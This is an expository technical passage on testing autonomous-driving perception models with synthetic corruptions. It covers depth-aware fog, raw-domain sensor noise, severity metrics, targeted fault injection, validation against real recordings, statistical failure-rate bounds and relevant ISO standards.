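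An engineer can avoid this by adding noise to the raw sensor values, at the strength the camera formula gives for each brightness, and then running the normal image processing. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduced a benchmark that applies synthetic corruptions, such as changes in light, weather, blur and sensor noise, to raw images. Earlier robustness benchmarks mostly started from finished images. If no raw files exist, software can approximately reverse the processing. *RAWild* (2026) describes this technique as a way to create raw training data.

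The original picture already contains some noise, and *Rawgment* (2022) corrects for it. The invented camera from earlier has a noise of 5 electrons in darkness, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons has a noise variance of 100 + 25 = 125. To simulate half the light, the software halves the pixel's value, which divides the variance by four, to 31. A real camera at half the light would have a variance of 50 + 25 = 75, so the software should add only 44. If it treated the original as noise-free and added the full 75, the total would be 106, about 40% too much.

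### Using distance to add fog

The effect of fog depends on distance, so simulating sensor noise more realistically does not help with it. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) presents 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or shape of the scene. For motion blur, the software turns the image into a cloud of points, moves a virtual camera through it and combines the resulting views, so near objects smear more than distant ones. For fog, it applies the standard fog formula described earlier to each pixel.

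Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a value of 40, the fog has a value of 200, and the fog density $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre. At 50 metres, the share of light that gets through is $e^{-0.03 \times 50} = 0.223$, so the coat's new value is

$$40 \times 0.223 + 200 \times 0.777 = 164.$$

At 10 metres, the same coat would have a value of 81. Software that ignored distance would give both coats the same haze.

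The formula describes light, but the values in a finished image have usually passed through a gamma curve. The engineer should therefore convert them to light values, apply the fog and convert them back. With a gamma of 2.2, this makes a large difference to how well the coat stands out against a wall at the same distance:

| | Clear air | Fog applied to finished values | Fog applied to light values |
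|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 40 | 164 | 179 |
| Wall | 120 | 182 | 186 |
| Difference | 80 | 18 | 7 |

In this example, the shortcut leaves more than twice as much contrast as the fog would, so a detector might pass the test but miss the pedestrian on the road.

Kar and colleagues had few labelled photographs of real corruptions, so they compared their focus blur with blur from Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. They measured the errors of one model, which estimated the direction each surface faces, on both versions of the same scenes. The errors correlated at 0.80, much higher than with ordinary two-dimensional blur. This supports their simulation of focus blur, but the comparison used no real photographs and did not cover fog or Gaussian noise.

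Their results also show how a simpler test can understate an improvement. They trained one model with the ImageNet-C corruptions and another with depth-aware changes as well. The second model's error was 8% lower on the simple corruptions but 24% lower on the After Effects images. (Its training included a similar focus blur, so it had an advantage there.)

Most recordings lack exact depth, so Kar and colleagues also tried depth estimates from a neural network. On indoor scenes, the correlation between a model's errors with estimated depth and its errors with true depth was 0.79. Simulating fog on a road requires more accurate depth, because distances are longer and contrast falls exponentially with distance. If the software places a pedestrian at 35 metres when the true distance is 50, the simulated fog leaves 35% of the contrast instead of 22%. Such errors may have contributed to the poor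 results of synthetic fog training described earlier.

### Severity in physical units

"Fog, level 3" is useful only for comparisons within one benchmark. Visibility in metres also applies on the road. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, then

$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta},$$

so the fog in the example has a visibility of 100 metres. Weather stations record visibility, which gives the engineer an estimate of how often each severity occurs. The calculation requires distances in metres, from lidar or stereo cameras for example, because many depth networks estimate only which parts of a scene are nearer.

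Even a good result can be hard to use if it isn't in physical units. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, for example, Aher's camera monitor warned an average of 0.47 units before an object detector failed. Nobody can convert that into metres of visibility or seconds of warning.

Kar and colleagues set their severities differently. Where a corruption had a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted it until the average structural similarity (SSIM), a score for how alike two images are, was the same at each level. This makes the two benchmarks comparable, but the answer depends on the score. Becker and colleagues, whose 2026 taxonomy sorts image faults by cause and appearance, measured the strength of the usual severity levels in three ways:

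| Measure | Gaussian noise, level 1 | Gaussian noise, level 5 | Fog, level 1 | Fog, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR in decibels (lower is stronger) | 22.3 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 11.8 |
| 1 − SSIM (higher is stronger) | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.163 | 0.207 |
| LPIPS (higher is stronger) | 0.329 | 0.664 | 0.206 | 0.404 |

The mildest fog is stronger than the heaviest noise by SSIM, but weaker than the mildest noise by LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. An engineer therefore cannot match fog and noise on a single image score and assume that they are equally hard for a model.

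Becker and colleagues measure the levels but leave them unchanged. They warn that the scores describe the image and do not predict how a model will perform. The measurements can still explain odd degradation curves. For example, the elastic distortion in ImageNet-C is much stronger at level 2 (12.8 decibels) than at level 5 (18.2), so a model may improve between those levels because the images are easier.

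### Making perturbations last and combine

A video test should also reproduce how long a perturbation lasts. For dirt, the software can keep the same mask over the lens in every frame. For noise that changes gradually, it can calculate the noise in frame $t$ from the noise in the frame before:

$$n_t = a\,n_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;\sigma z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a new set of standard normal values and $a$ is between 0 and 1. Every single frame then contains ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, so a model that processes frames one at a time gets the same average score whatever $a$ is. A tracker may not. With $a = 0$ the noise is new in every frame, and with $a = 0.98$ it takes about a second, at 30 frames per second, for the correlation to fall by half. The engineer should estimate $a$ from real recordings.

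Combinations of corruptions matter because two together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, as rain and noise did to OSTrack. But 12 corruptions at five severities give 1,650 pairs, and many never occur. Aher therefore limited his training images to at most two compatible corruptions, excluding pairs such as heavy rain with heavy snow. He also excluded extreme glare in severe darkness, but headlights on an unlit road can cause that, so engineers should check such exclusions against real recordings.

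When a test combines corruptions, the software must also apply them in the right order. Becker and colleagues' taxonomy divides the causes of corruption into four stages: the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, and data transfer. Fog should come before motion blur, and motion blur before sensor noise. If the software added the noise first and then averaged nine pixels to imitate blur, it would cut the noise to a third of its proper strength.

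### Searching for dangerous cases

Engineers with a safety background have used synthetic perturbations to find weaknesses instead of estimating average performance. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) tested several systems that detect people. They applied standard image changes and also used depth from stereo cameras to simulate haze and poor focus. Barely perceptible changes sometimes drastically reduced performance. The researchers could also sometimes predict how a detector would cope with the depth-based changes without depth data, so in those cases the simpler test was an adequate proxy for the more realistic one.

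*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* measures how much the rate of false detections must rise for a detector to find a person again after the image is degraded, which is more informative than counting misses. If haze lowers the detector's confidence score for a person, an engineer can lower the threshold to find that person again, but the detector will then report more people who are not there. In the worst examples, under moderate blur and haze, the rate of false detections would have to rise by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A detector with one false detection per 10,000 images would then produce between one in every ten images and ten in every image. These examples cover blur and haze, not Gaussian noise, and they are the images with the largest changes for one detector, so they do not show how common the problem was.

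Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for the moments when a fault matters most. They tested two complete driving systems, from Nvidia and Baidu, in simulation. They changed values inside the software, for example by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting a detected obstacle, rather than adding noise to images.

A car is safe, in their definition, as long as its safety potential is positive:

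$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without a collision and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop. In one of their examples, another vehicle changes lanes and cuts $\delta$ from 20 metres to 2. A brief throttle fault that would have been harmless a moment earlier now causes a crash.

Jha and colleagues began the search by recording a simulated drive without faults. They used a Bayesian network, a model of how the system's variables affect one another, to estimate what each fault would do at each moment. If they estimated that a fault would reduce a positive $\delta$ to zero or less, they ran the full simulation with that fault.

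The search took less than four hours and selected 561 faults, of which 460 (82%) caused a hazard in the full simulation. By comparison, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused none. Without the network's guidance, faults caused hazards only when they lasted for many consecutive frames.

Jha and colleagues estimate that testing all 98,400 faults on their list would have taken 615 days, and say their search is 3,690 times faster. That speedup excludes the 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults. With those hours included, the method is about 250 times faster.

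The search chose faults that were likely to be dangerous, so the 82% is not a failure rate for real driving. All the hazards came from 68 of 7,200 simulated moments, often when a pedestrian first appeared or the car began to brake. An engineer could test perception the same way, by applying the most compute-intensive simulations of fog or glare to the moments when a missed detection would cause a collision.

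*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) also searches for failures, in this case of lidar systems in bad weather. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to look for failures that are likely to occur. Otherwise, the search could return weather sequences that no car will ever encounter.

### Checking the proxy against real recordings

Even a test that looks realistic needs to be checked to see whether it predicts real results. Before anyone sees those results, the engineer should write down a prediction that names the corruption, the severity and the score. One such prediction might be "At visibilities of 50 to 100 metres, detector B will miss at least five percentage points more pedestrians than detector A."

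An engineer who chooses a corruption after seeing the results can nearly always find one that seems to predict real performance. Suppose 15 corruptions have no relationship with real performance, and the engineer compares each with the real scores of 26 models. If the corruptions are independent, there is about a 32% chance that at least one will show a correlation above 0.39, which would look statistically significant on its own. This is one reason to be cautious about using synthetic frost to predict performance in real fog.

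The second step is to allow for accuracy on clean images, since better models tend to do better everywhere. Effective robustness does this for single models. For a whole group, the engineer can calculate the partial correlation, which measures how closely the synthetic and real scores are related among models with the same clean accuracy:

$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r_{SR} - r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}},$$

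where $S$, $R$ and $C$ are the synthetic, real and clean scores. Suppose the synthetic and real scores have a correlation of 0.80, and the clean and real scores one of 0.85. If the synthetic and clean scores have a correlation of 0.90, the partial correlation is only 0.15, and the noise test adds little to an ordinary accuracy test. If they have a correlation of 0.70, it is 0.54, and the noise test is useful.

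The engineer would need about 100 independent models to estimate a partial correlation near zero to within about ±0.2, far more than the 23 in the comparison on driving videos.

This check needs real recordings that were not used to adjust the simulation. If an engineer tuned the fog density until the synthetic scores matched one foggy drive, a match on that drive is no evidence that the result carries over to others. The check needs other roads and other days, and preferably another camera and models that were not used in the tuning. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* advises that even if one model beats another at every perturbation strength, engineers should confirm its advantage with data from actual operation before deploying it.

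### Counting independent trials

A test without any failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$. The largest rate compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

With 600 independent trials and no failures, the engineer can therefore claim a failure rate below 3/600, or 0.5%. With one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7. To show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000, the engineer would need 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. Few teams can film that many in fog, which explains the appeal of synthetic tests.

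Software can multiply the number of images without adding independent scenes. Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, presents a collection of driving videos with 12 synthetic corruptions, including Gaussian noise, at five severities. It contains 600 corrupted clips, but they all come from the same ten clean clips of 4.3 seconds each, recorded in Michigan on two days. If a model never fails on them, its bound depends on what the engineer counts:

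| Unit counted | Number | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted frames | 76,800 | 0.004% |
| Corrupted clips | 600 | 0.5% |
| Original scenes | 10 | 26% |

Only the last row supports a claim about new roads, and only if the ten scenes are a random sample of the roads where the car will drive. With so few trials, the exact formula gives 26%, not 30%.

For average scores, the truth often lies somewhere between 10 and 600 trials. If results for two clips from the same scene have a correlation of $\rho$, and each scene supplies $m$ clips, then $N$ clips are worth about

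$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m = 60$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the 600 clips are worth 32. A team that can afford to process 600 clips would learn more about new roads from 600 different scenes with one corruption each. The ten-scene design is better for a different purpose, comparing corruptions with one another, because the scene stays the same.

DRIVE-C also splits its clips into a development half and a test half, and every scene appears in both. A team that tunes a model on the development half will therefore test it on the same scenes. A fair test on new scenes requires all the clips from each scene to be in the same half.

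Random fault injection has a similar limit. Jha and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults and found no hazards. If the injections were independent, that would imply a hazard rate below 0.06%, but only for faults chosen in the same random way in the same few simulated drives. The targeted search of three of those drives found 460 hazards in two of them.

### What the standards ask for

Several standards deal with perturbations, but they leave most of the choice of tests and pass marks to developers.

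- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but its sensors or software are not good enough for the situation. It asks developers to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, such as glare, and to evaluate the risk from both known and unknown scenarios. A noise test contributes evidence only if the noise represents one of these conditions.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It asks for safety requirements on AI components, suitable data, and an argument, supported by evidence, that the components meet the requirements.
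- The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second deals with formal methods, which prove that a network's output stays within limits for a defined set of inputs.
- IEEE 2020 (a number, not a year) covers the image quality of automotive cameras, including noise and flare. It concerns the camera and not the perception model, but its measurements can supply realistic settings for a simulation.

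### Why keep the simple Gaussian test

Adding Gaussian noise to images is still worth doing, because it needs no depth data, raw files or camera measurements, and a team can run the test on every new version of its software.

Synthetic noise is also exactly repeatable, which makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version of a classifier is right on 810 of 1,000 noisy images and the new version on 790. If the versions were tested on different images, that two-point difference could easily be chance. But if both received the same images with the same noise, an engineer can count the images that only one version got right. If the old version alone was right on 35 and the new version alone on 15, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the update probably made the classifier worse under noise. The cause might be a mistake in how the new version scales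 pixel values, which the team can fix whether or not the noise resembles fog.

The simple test can also reveal a weakness that more realistic corruptions do not reveal. Aher tested a model that estimates a camera's health from its images. In DRIVE-C, the model's estimates followed the severity of motion blur well, with a correlation of 0.73 with the correct health scores. Under Gaussian noise, the correlation was −0.16, so the model could not tell mild noise from severe noise.
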